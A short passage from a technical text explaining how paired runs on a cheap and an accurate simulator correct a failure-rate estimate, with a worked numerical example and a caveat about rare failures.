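with $N$ cheap runs and $n$ pairs. Suppose 3 percent of 10,000 cheap runs fail. Of 100 other starts run on both simulators, 4 fail on the accurate one, and 3 of those also fail on the cheap one. The correction is one percentage point, so the estimate is 4 percent, with a standard error of about 1 point. The 100 accurate runs alone would have a standard error of 2 points, and it would take about 380 of them to match the combined estimate.

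This correction works less well when failures are rare, because the pairs may contain no disagreements. If 100 pairs all agree, the correction is zero and appears exact, but the simulators could still disagree on up to 3 percent of starts.
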